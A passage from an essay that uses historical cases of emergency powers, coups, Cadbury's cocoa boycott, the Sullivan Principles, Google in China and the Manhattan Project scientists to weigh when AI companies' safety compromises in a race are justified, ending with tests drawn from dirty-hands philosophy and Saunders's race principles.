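A few famous cases can support almost any theory, so comparisons across many countries are useful. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. That increase is relative, so if, hypothetically, 4% of democracies started to decline in an ordinary year, 7% would in an emergency year and the other 93% would not.

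The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), gave 59% for the same number of countries and the same years. The two researchers wrote in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that they had used 54 cases of substantial decline, as judged by country experts, and had accounted for economic development and inequality. Of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency, 86% eventually collapsed.

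These figures do not show that emergencies cause the decline. Governments declare emergencies when a country is already in trouble, and a coup attempt or an insurgency can damage a democracy whatever the government does. A leader already planning to take more power may also declare an emergency as a first step. The 2019 title's comparison with a fever fits this possibility, since a fever can be a symptom of an illness as well as making it worse.

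Natural disasters allow a better test because governments don't cause them in order to seize power. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared after man-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared after natural disasters were not. This suggests that much of the danger comes from the situation or the leader rather than the emergency powers themselves. Leaders can still exploit natural disasters, though. Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane in 1930 to impose martial law on the Dominican Republic, and he ruled it for decades.

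Governments do not always keep the powers they gain in a crisis. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) measured how quickly countries recovered their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions after 850 emergencies, and found that a fair share recovered very rapidly. The study comes close to testing the popular "ratchet" theory, which Good Authority describes as the view that governments expand their powers in a crisis and never fully give them up. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more extra power during the emergency, and in some countries it may never have happened.

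Written limits help only if leaders obey them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Their book *State of Emergency* explains that this covers governments that declared the emergency improperly, exceeded their powers or kept it in place past the maximum term. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was stronger. Even leaders who usually respect the law may break it when they think the danger is great enough.

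Peltz found less abuse where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, President Yoon Suk-Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to take over parliament. The attempt failed overnight because crowds and parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated, and Yoon lost his office. In Hungary, by contrast, Viktor Orbán's government moved from an emergency over migration to one over Covid and another over the war in Ukraine, so it always had a current reason to keep its emergency powers. But the institute chose five countries that had all become less democratic, so its study cannot show how often emergencies end well.

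### Coups that promised elections

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes the closest modern match for Machiavelli's puzzle, which it calls a promissory coup. The plotters overthrow an elected government, say they are defending democracy, and promise elections as soon as possible. Such promises accompanied 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards.

Bermeo followed up the twelve coups of this kind that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012. In Haiti, foreign intervention reversed the coup before its leaders had kept their promise to hold elections. Elections followed the other eleven, after five months in Honduras but more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. The plotters or their preferred candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Political and civil rights improved substantially only in Lesotho.

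So most of these leaders kept the part of their promise that was easy to check, but few fulfilled its purpose. Similarly, a company could restore an old safety rule in a form that no longer constrained what the company did.

Yahya Jammeh, who took power in Gambia in a coup, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. He left the next month, only after both West African troops had crossed the border and other governments had arranged his exile.

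### Peaceful and violent campaigns

If people who win by bad means tend to rule badly, violent movements should leave fewer democracies behind than peaceful ones. In *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They found that nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to succeed, fully or partly, and more likely to leave a lasting democracy. Bartkowski (2017) reports their figures for how likely a country was to be a democracy five years after the campaign ended.

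| | Nonviolent campaign | Violent campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign succeeded | 57% | 6% |
| Campaign failed | 35% | 4% |

The bottom row casts doubt on the strong support that the top row seems to give Machiavelli. People whose campaign failed never took power, so their methods can't have affected how they used it. Yet democracy was far more common after failed nonviolent campaigns than after successful violent ones. Bartkowski thinks peaceful campaigns promote democracy even when they fail, and he may be right. It could also be a selection effect, if peaceful campaigns happen mostly in countries that already have a better chance of democracy.

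To illustrate how large such an effect can be, suppose that 60% of campaigns in favourable countries lead to democracy, compared with 10% in unfavourable countries, whatever methods the campaigns use.

| | In favourable countries | In unfavourable countries | Total democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nonviolent campaigns | 80, leading to 48 democracies | 20, leading to 2 | 50 |
| 100 violent campaigns | 20, leading to 12 democracies | 80, leading to 8 | 20 |

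Nonviolence seems to make democracy two and a half times as likely, although in this example it makes no difference at all.

Chenoweth and Stephan knew that their list might miss campaigns that governments crushed early, so they asked experts to look for omissions. They argued that violent campaigns could be missing for the same reason. Bethke and Pinckney (2019), in *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy*, also point out that Chenoweth and Stephan's study included countries that were already democracies. Bethke and Pinckney compared similar countries before and after a transition and still found that nonviolent resistance improved the democracy that followed, mainly by expanding freedom of expression and association.

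Reanalyses of the original data have cast doubt on the results. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, found that the main results on success were highly sensitive to missing cases and to the choice of variables. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that the book misstated some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that modest changes to the analysis undermine others. They emphasize that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Peaceful methods may well lead to better government, but the comparison of 57% with 6% greatly overstates what anyone has shown about cause and effect.

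### What separated return from no return

The historical cases differ in four ways that might explain who gave power or principles back.

| Case | Fixed term | Outside enforcer | Clear end to the emergency | Safe exit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman dictators | Yes | Senate and courts | Usually | Yes | Almost always |
| Sulla | No | None | When he judged his reforms complete | Yes | Yes, but Caesar followed |
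| Cromwell | No | None except his own army | No | No | No |
| Lincoln | Yes, as president | Congress, voters and courts | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through others |
| SPD in 1914 | No | Members and voters, weakly | Yes, but four years away | Doubtful | Too late to affect the war |

Sulla is hard to explain because he resigned without a deadline or anyone to enforce one. Either a safe exit can sometimes be enough, or he was unusual. Cromwell's constitution set dates for parliaments, but they did little to constrain him because he could dissolve any parliament that met. The SPD knew what would count as the end of the emergency, but this did not help much because its promise applied to the years before the emergency ended.

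There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributes. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a country with strong courts can usually both remove a leader and protect him afterwards. Still, the evidence is strongest for an outside enforcer, because the cross-country studies also support it, and weakest for good intentions. Cromwell probably had good intentions, but he did not restore a settled parliament.

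### How far a ruler resembles a company

An AI company is in some ways easier to hold to its word than a ruler, because it has no army and courts could enforce its promises if someone turned them into law. Its founders can also give up power more safely than Cromwell could, since they can resign and remain rich and free.

The company itself may not be able to reverse its compromises safely. Sulla retired after he had beaten his rivals, but a company that restored an expensive safeguard in the middle of the race could lose customers and staff to competitors. This makes it more like the SPD, which feared for its organization, than like Sulla. The urge to protect the organization may be even stronger at a company, because many of its staff own shares as well as drawing salaries. Companies and scientists who stayed in harmful work to improve it are a closer comparison for AI companies than any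 ruler.

The AI race also has no agreed end. Lincoln's emergency ended when the Confederate armies surrendered, but a company that takes the lead can always say it might fall behind again. A new rival or a new model can give it a new reason to hurry, much as one Hungarian emergency replaced another. Even if the company restored an old promise to pause, it could not take back what its rivals had already learned from its discoveries.

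A company whose superintelligence gave it more force than most states would resemble a ruler much more closely, because no court could make it keep a promise to share that power or give it up. The public would have to hope that it gave up power voluntarily, as Sulla did, and even he killed a great many people before he retired.

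## Companies and scientists who stayed in to do good

Other companies and individuals stayed in work that troubled them, hoping to improve it, before AI companies did. A British chocolate maker, an American minister who wrote rules for companies in South Africa, Google's executives and the physicists who built the atomic bomb all gave similar reasons for staying. Their promises, the time they took to leave and what happened to other people in the meantime are well documented.

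### Cadbury and the cocoa of São Tomé

In 1901 William Cadbury, who bought raw materials for his family's chocolate company, heard rumours that slaves were growing cocoa on São Tomé and Príncipe, two Portuguese islands off West Africa. Soon afterwards he learned of a plantation for sale there whose listed assets included two hundred black labourers, valued at £3,555. The Cadburys were Quakers, whose church had long campaigned against slavery. They were also buying 45% of their beans from the islands, according to *Background paper of the origins of the endowment* (2024) from the Barrow Cadbury Trust, a charity founded with the family's money.

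Portugal had abolished slavery in the 1870s, so the islands' workers were legally contract labourers, but traders bought or seized them in Angola and marched them to the coast. A tribunal there recorded that they had volunteered for five years' work, and almost none ever went home.

William went to Lisbon in 1903 to confront the planters, who denied everything, and Portuguese officials, who promised a new labour law. The company kept buying the planters' cocoa. William wanted evidence strong enough to bring his competitors, especially Fry's, into a joint agreement. Britain bought only about 5% of the islands' cocoa, by the Trust's figure, so the planters could easily have sold Cadbury's share to others. George Cadbury, who ran the company, also worried that buying elsewhere would hurt the workers.

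The company and its partners chose Joseph Burtt to investigate, and he spent about nine months learning Portuguese before he left. The journalist Henry Nevinson began publishing his own findings in August 1905, estimating that the islands held 33,000 slave labourers and that a fifth of them died each year. Burtt found much the same, but he and a colleague did not finish their work until April 1907. *Brethren and the Sao Tomé Cocoa Slavery Controversy* (Grass, 2023) recounts that the Foreign Office then asked Cadbury to say nothing until diplomats had presented the report to Portugal, which they did not do until November.

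The British government was a poor choice of partner for Cadbury because it wanted to keep a supply of contract labour from Portuguese Mozambique for South Africa's mines, and it had known about labour conditions on São Tomé for years. Stone, in *The Foreign Office and Forced Labour in Portuguese West Africa, 1894-1914*, quotes a British consul who reported in 1897 that the labour contract was "a sham". Officials decided to leave the matter alone. Another consul, Roger Casement, reported in 1902 that not one of the thousands shipped to the islands was known to have returned. Cadbury spent years collecting proof of what these consuls had already told the Foreign Office.

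The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, later testified that he had advised the company not to agitate in public until his office had approached Portugal (United Press Association, *Slave-Grown Cocoa*). The Cadburys kept quiet. George Cadbury also part-owned a newspaper, the *Daily News*, and he and his fellow directors told its editor not to mention São Tomé. In June 1907 the three big Quaker chocolate firms, Cadbury, Fry and Rowntree, met to discuss a boycott and decided to give the diplomats more time.

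In September 1908 a rival newspaper, the *Standard*, accused Cadbury of hypocrisy for treating its English workers well while profiting from slavery. Cadbury sued for libel. William then spent five months in Africa with Burtt and found that Portugal had not carried out the reforms it had promised him in 1907. In March 1909 the three firms stopped buying. In a statement that appeared in The Spectator's *Slave-Grown Cocoa* (1909), they set a clear test for buying again: workers had to be free to refuse a contract and to go home at the end of it, "not merely on paper but in actual fact". The firms had never published a similar test for stopping. The boycott came six months after the *Standard*'s attack, so nobody can be sure the firms would have acted then without that attack.

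The trial lasted seven days. The *Standard* had to justify what the judge called a charge of "deliberate dishonest hypocrisy", that Cadbury had only pretended to fight slavery so that it could keep profiting from it. The newspaper called no witnesses, and according to *The Spectator*, the judge noted that everyone who had dealt with the Cadburys believed in their good faith. After about an hour, the jury found for Cadbury and awarded it a farthing, a quarter of an old penny. The sum may have been so small because Cadbury had not claimed any loss of business, but the jurors may also have thought that an honest company could have moved faster.

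By then, leaving was fairly cheap. West Africa's share of the company's cocoa had fallen from 60% in 1903 to 32% in 1908, according to figures Grass quotes, and the company argued in court that it had nothing to gain or lose by changing its policy. It had also given its profits from São Tomé cocoa between 1902 and 1908 to good causes, which is a kind of penalty, though the workers on the islands don't seem to have received the money.

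How much the delay harmed those workers is harder to estimate. Traders shipped about 4,000 people a year to the islands in the decade to 1907, so roughly 32,000 arrived in the eight years between the first rumours and the boycott. Most of them would have been shipped whatever Cadbury did. If Britain really bought 5% of the cocoa, and the planters had cut their imports of workers to match lost sales, a full British boycott in 1901 would have spared about 1,600 people. That estimate is probably too high. In The Spectator's *Slave Labour on Cocoa Plantations* (1909), Burtt complained that the boycotted cocoa was simply going to America, and he asked how the workers benefited, since it made no difference to them where the planters sold it. The same letter shows that shipments grew during the delay, reaching a rate of nearly 6,000 a year in 1908.

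The years of silence may therefore have done more harm than the purchases. The Trust credits publicity from the trial with finally getting American manufacturers and the Portuguese government to act, and Portugal publicly outlawed the trade by the end of 1909. The trial ended only that December, so earlier pressure must have helped too. If publicity made the difference, the company had gone years without using its most effective means of pressure because a government asked it not to.

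Cadbury's patient work had some effect. In 1908 William secretly paid a missionary, Charles Swan, to collect testimony in Angola, and asked him to destroy their letters so that the *Standard* could not say Cadbury had influenced him. Swan wrote a book, and copies reached several members of the government that took power in Portugal's 1910 revolution. That government was more willing to act than the one before it, but the results were still modest. The Trust says 14,000 people returned to Angola, but Grass cites a 1913 count of about 2,000 freed and 37,000 still on the islands. The Trust's figure could be right only if most of them returned after that count. Forced labour continued on the islands in some form until independence in 1975.

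Barrow Cadbury Trust has since apologized, calling the company's response "well intentioned but slow".

### Leon Sullivan's deadline

Leon Sullivan, a civil rights activist who led a large Black church in Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 as its first Black director. He first pressed GM and other American companies to leave South Africa, where apartheid denied the Black majority political rights and segregated daily life by race. By 1975 he had not persuaded any of them, according to The Harvard Crimson. In March 1977 he published a code of conduct for the companies that were staying.

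According to Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles*, the code called on American companies in South Africa to desegregate their canteens and offices, pay people equally for equal work, and train and promote Black staff. In its early years, it asked mostly for changes companies could make in their own workplaces. Many opponents of apartheid wanted sanctions and divestment instead, and *Black Power in the Boardroom* describes the code as an alternative to these. The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a conservative attack on the code as a burden on business, says the code was meant partly "to mute criticism" of American companies there.

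But Sullivan kept making the code stricter. In 1984 he added a demand that companies recognize Black trade unions, and in 1985 he required them to work against the laws that upheld apartheid. According to Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*, he wrote in his memoirs that the principles "became more ambitious" every year and that he had compromised at times to win support. He started with a weak standard that companies would accept and then raised it, which is the opposite of the usual worry about compromise. He also had outside help enforcing it. Signatories paid an annual fee, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little rated each of them every year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986).

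By 1983, 146 companies had signed Leon Sullivan's code for employers in South Africa and had spent more than $78 million on the programme. *Leon Sullivan's Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement*, in the Los Angeles Times, credited the code with materially improving the lives of thousands of Black workers. Millions of other Black South Africans had no job or worked for employers that had not signed, and no code for employers could give any of them the vote.

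In May 1985 Sullivan announced that if apartheid was still in force in two years, he would call on every American company to leave South Africa. He told Christianity Today, in *What Is Solution to South Africa's Racial Problems*, that he would do this even though it would mean lost jobs and less American influence, and that he would also ask for a total American embargo.

Apartheid was still in place when the deadline passed on 31 May 1987. Three days later Sullivan abandoned his own code, called for an embargo and asked the companies to leave by March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. He hoped they would sell to buyers who promoted equal opportunity. *Disinvestment* reported that Mangosuthu Buthelezi, chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland, objected that Sullivan had excluded himself from the events that would bring about his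 ideals. People at AI companies make the same argument against resigning.

Sullivan could keep his word partly because he would not lose business by doing so. More than 100 companies, including General Motors, had already sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before his call, but they had other reasons to leave, including unrest, a weak economy, shareholder campaigns and the sanctions Congress passed in 1986. Nearly 200 were still there when he spoke. They responded less promptly than he did, and some stayed past his second deadline. Many of the companies that left sold to local managers and kept supplying them with parts and brand names. South Africa's government began to dismantle apartheid in 1990 and held elections open to all races in 1994. Sanctions and company withdrawals were among many pressures on the government, and nobody has isolated their effect.

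Sullivan's ten years of engagement may also have delayed those pressures, if the code made it respectable for companies to stay. But his call for withdrawal was more persuasive after he had spent a decade trying everything else than it had been in the early 1970s.

### Google's search engine for China

Until 2006 people in China could use Google's ordinary site, and the Chinese authorities filtered it themselves. That January Google launched Google.cn, which left out results the government wanted hidden. Yahoo and Microsoft had recently made similar decisions, as OpenNet Initiative's *Google China* noted.

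Google published its reasons two days later in *Google in China* (McLaughlin, 2006). McLaughlin, the company's senior policy counsel, wrote that Google.com was unreachable from China about 10% of the time and often slow, and that Google News was never available. He admitted that filtering "clearly compromises our mission", but argued that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population would compromise it far more. He called the decision a "hard compromise" that might feel less satisfying than "a withdrawal on principle".

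Google set itself some limits. It would tell users when it had removed results, and it would not offer email or blogs in China until it could protect people's privacy. The second limit was more valuable because it left Google with no private messages in China to hand to the police. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* confirmed that Google told Google.cn users when results were censored, but not what was missing.

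McLaughlin's argument depended on how much better the new site was than the alternatives, one of which was Google.com. At the end of May, China blocked Google.com in most provinces, according to Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group quoted in *Google Caught in China's Internet Blockade*. For a time, most Chinese users could reach only the censored version. Google hadn't caused the block, but by offering a censored substitute it may have made blocking Google.com less unpopular.

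Google had also said in 2006 that it would monitor conditions in China and "not hesitate to reconsider" if it could not achieve its aims, but it set no date or measure for deciding this. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) quoted this promise and announced that the company would no longer censor its search results there. It gave two reasons. Hackers in China had broken into Google's systems and stolen intellectual property, apparently while trying to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and limits on free speech online had tightened over the previous year.

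Google could cite the promise as a public reason to leave, but the theft of its own property seems to have determined when it left. China had been censoring the web and jailing critics throughout those four years.

In March 2010 Google began redirecting its Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. It kept its research and advertising staff in China, as Deccan Herald's *Google moves Chinese site to Hong Kong, stops censoring results* reported. When officials threatened to revoke its licence that June, it replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010).

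Google gave up little revenue by leaving China, which analysts at the time thought brought in only one or two per cent of the company's total. Its local rival Baidu was already well ahead there. Chinese users gained little from Google's departure. The government's filters still blocked sensitive results from Hong Kong, Baidu took over most of Google's searches, and China has blocked nearly all of Google's services since 2014.

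Google later tried to return to China. In August 2018 *The Intercept* revealed that a team had been working since the previous year on Dragonfly, a censored search app for China that would block sites about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. It also reported that a prototype linked people's searches to their phone numbers, so Google was considering giving up part of the protection it had insisted on in 2006. Most of Google's staff knew nothing about the project. About 1,400 signed a letter demanding more openness, and several resigned. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the work much as McLaughlin had, by pointing out that China had a fifth of the world's population.

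That December, Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch the app "right now", and in July 2019 another executive told senators that Google had ended the project. China had become more repressive since 2010, so Google's reasons for leaving still applied, but its managers were willing to reconsider because the market had grown enormously. The leak and the staff's protests did more to keep Google out of China than its 2010 decision to leave.

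### The scientists who stayed to finish the bomb

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team, hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands to hold back the Germans.

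Towards the end of 1944 it became clear that Germany had given up on an atomic bomb. British scientists may have known this as early as the summer of 1943, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but they made no great effort to tell the Americans, who didn't believe what they did hear. The news removed Rotblat's whole reason for his work, and he asked to go home.

The laboratory's security officers compiled a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, and the head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, the physicist Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once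 it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Because he couldn't explain his reasons, his departure could not set an example, unlike Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Rotblat later tried to explain why others with the same motive had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious whether the theory would work, so they put off any debate about the bomb until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its further use once peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

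In early 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos to ask why the scientists there were still building the bomb. He recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982) that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him he would get into trouble with security, but then joined the roughly twenty people who attended and dominated the discussion. Oppenheimer pointed out that countries would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and that if the army kept the bomb secret, they would plan the peace without knowing about it. The scientists agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it to the world, partly because "if we could do it, then anybody could do it".

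The argument was serious, but it depended on testing the bomb before the San Francisco conference ended. The conference ended on 26 June 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. The scientists carried on, and there is no record of another meeting. According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), Richard Feynman, who was also at Los Alamos, told the BBC many years later that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

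The people in charge had never shared the scientists' reason. Byers quotes the minutes of a military committee that in May 1943 was already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target. In March 1945 Groves recorded that he and a senior official agreed Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". He also worried that if anybody flinched from using the bomb, the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work would suffer.

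Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, where work had slowed, made the most thorough attempt to change course. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* on 11 June against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building it so fast. They warned that if the United States used it on a city, the country would lose the trust it needed to negotiate international control, and an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. They suggested showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. If a race was inevitable, they added, the country should keep quiet and delay its start as long as possible. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about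 four years after Hiroshima.

James Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save, although the report did discuss them. Historians aren't sure whether Stimson ever read it. His advisory committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

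Four senior scientists then considered the question for the committee. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer signed for the group. They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems, which fits badly with their firm answer to one. The committee agreed with them on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. A later petition against attacking Japan without first offering terms got 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at the project's plant in Oak Ridge, but it did not reach Stimson or President Truman before Hiroshima.

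When the army released the Franck Report in 1946, its censors inked out several passages that contained no technical secrets. The historian Alex Wellerstein later recovered one of the sentences. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), he reads it as expressing a fear that a surprise attack "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

The bombs killed more than 100,000 people, and perhaps twice that many, by the end of 1945. One man's departure did nothing to prevent this, but if a few dozen key people had left in December 1944, they might have delayed the bomb by months. An official American survey concluded after the war that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb. Many historians doubt that, and every extra month of fighting would have killed a great many people. So even in hindsight, it is unclear whether the scientists who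 stayed saved lives or added to the deaths.

Several of them did return to their principles afterwards. Wilson, a pacifist before the war, refused to take part in any more secret weapons work. The Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. But as Rotblat had seen at the time, his colleagues had put off the argument until it was too late to affect the decision they cared about most. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently himself if a similar situation arose.

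### What the four cases have in common

| | Cadbury | Sullivan | Google in China | Atomic scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for staying | To gather proof and press for reform | To improve conditions, since companies refused to leave | To give Chinese users better access to information | To beat Germany, then to end the war or inform the peace |
| Condition for leaving | None published | Apartheid still in force on 31 May 1987 | Failure to achieve its aims, with no date or measure | None agreed |
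| Time taken | 8 years | 10 years, but 3 days after the deadline | 4 years | Weeks for Rotblat; most others stayed to the end |
| Cost of leaving | High in 1901, low by 1909 | Low for Sullivan, higher for the companies | Perhaps 1–2% of revenue | Suspicion, silence and possibly a career |
| What the delay cost others | Years of silence while traders shipped about 32,000 people | Perhaps slower pressure on apartheid | Four years of censored results | Help in building bombs that killed over 100,000 |
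| What changed | Some workers went home, but forced labour continued | Many companies left; apartheid ended years later | Little for users; Google later tried to return | Civilian control at home, but an arms race abroad |

Sullivan acted most promptly once his condition was met, and only he had publicly set a date. Because of that date, he could not argue, as Cadbury and its partners did in 1907, that reform needed a little longer. Google's vaguer promise helped somewhat, because the company could quote it when it decided to leave, but Google alone judged when the promise applied. The physicists had made no promise, and most of them did not notice when their original reason no longer applied.

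Money seems to have mattered as well. Cadbury left after it had cut its dependence on West African beans, and Google left when it had little Chinese revenue to lose. Eight years later, when it stood to earn much more in China, Google prepared to compromise again. Leaving would be much harder for a frontier AI company, because its models are nearly all of its business.

Four cases are too few to prove any of this. Sullivan had a date, a public promise and no revenue at stake, so nobody can tell which made the difference. Even if setting a date had no effect, the only person to set one would still have a one in four chance of being the most prompt. As with the rulers, the cases people remember are also a biased sample. A company that stayed in a harmful trade for fifty years, always meaning to reform it, would probably not appear in the table.

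An exit can also undo less in AI than it did in cocoa or censored search. When Cadbury stopped buying, its money stopped reaching the planters, and when Google switched off its filter, it stopped censoring that day. Rotblat could withhold only his future work. An AI company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded or methods that rivals have learned. If it waits eight years to leave, as Cadbury did, it may be too late to prevent the harm it feared.

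## What a justified compromise would have to show

Cadbury, Google and most of the atomic scientists had respectable reasons for staying, so a respectable reason doesn't prove much. To judge whether an AI company's compromise was justified, an outsider needs things that are easier to check. The philosophers and critics who argue about dirty hands disagree about a great deal, but their arguments yield seven tests:

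1. The company names the wrong. Walzer wanted his politician to say that he was guilty. Nielsen would accept an admission of the costs but nothing more, since he thinks that someone who picks the lesser evil does no wrong.
2. No cleaner course would do. Walzer complained that terrorists who plead last resort have seldom tried anything else. Nielsen needs this test too, because a cleaner course with equally good results would be the lesser evil.
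3. The expected good is large enough and likely enough. Everyone who allows compromises accepts this, but they set the bar at different heights. Nielsen asks only for a better result than the alternatives, while a threshold deontologist wants the good to far exceed the harm.
4. Someone with authority has approved the decision or can overrule it. This comes from Dennis Thompson's claim that politicians with dirty hands act with our consent. People who deny that companies have any authority here think that failing this test is enough to condemn them.
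5. The decision is public. Nobody can consent to something they don't know about. Altman accepted this test for OpenAI when he promised to explain when, how and why its principles change.
6. The company states a condition and a date for going back. Coady's account of extrication requires a real effort to get out, and Sullivan's deadline shows what a date can add. A consequentialist would agree to a date if he distrusted his own future judgement.
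7. Someone other than the company exacts a price. Walzer took this from Camus. Levy and Meisels think it unjust to punish a person for doing what he had to do, though a consequentialist could support a penalty as a deterrent.

Coxon would still object to a company that passed all seven tests, because he thinks nobody should be in the race. The tests are demanding, but a leader in a real emergency can pass most of them. Lincoln, for example, suspended habeas corpus publicly, and Congress approved the suspension only until the rebellion ended. He did less well at acknowledging the wrong in it, since he mostly argued that the Constitution allowed it.

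### Saunders's principles for a race

William Saunders drew up a similar list in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), after three years on safety teams at OpenAI. He describes imagining himself as a 1940s physicist who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and hoping he would have resigned, as Rotblat did. He decided that simply choosing the act with the best expected results is unsafe for anyone whose picture of the world may be wrong, or whose colleagues may have influenced them without their noticing. He wanted rules that would limit the damage in that case.

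On his definition, a company is racing if it does something that would otherwise be bad because it thinks the world is better off if it wins than if a rival does. He proposes eight principles:

1. Seek as broad and legitimate an authority for decisions as circumstances allow.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
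4. Keep accurate intelligence about how close the race is.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt alternatives.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles. The safest default then, he thinks, is to leave.

Saunders has stricter standards than most critics of the companies for who should have a say in the decision. He objects that the government hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress. When a risk faces the whole world, he wants people outside the United States involved, and some effort to find out what the public thinks. He accepts that a company may stop short of consulting more people if doing so would take too long or give secrets to an enemy, but it should have a specific threat in mind. At minimum, somebody without a conflict of interest has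 to take part. He doesn't think the staff who made a system safe can fill that role, because people who have worked hard on something struggle to think critically about how it might fail.

Saunders also sets a high bar for evidence. He writes that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a serious risk to other people, but that benefits ten times as large might, if the company is confident its estimates aren't off by that much. The invented company that removed seven points of extinction risk by adding four would fall far short. He worries more about the harm from acting than the harm from holding back, because nobody could recover from the failures he has in mind. That reasoning works well for a developer with no rivals, but in a race, holding back can also end in an unrecoverable catastrophe if a rival causes it, so the tenfold margin needs more defence than he gives it.

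His own experience shows why he wanted rules. An early draft of OpenAI's safety framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated a critical risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether there might be cases where they would want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and they won. But the chief executive kept the final decision, and Saunders saw almost no serious attempt to find an alternative to racing. He resigned, and in April 2025 OpenAI loosened the commitment.

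### Margalit's rotten compromises

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that some compromises are never justified, even for the sake of peace. He calls these rotten compromises and defines them as agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one built on cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the Munich agreement with Hitler and the Allies' agreement at Yalta to send Soviet prisoners home, many against their will. He is much more tolerant of other compromises, including shabby ones.

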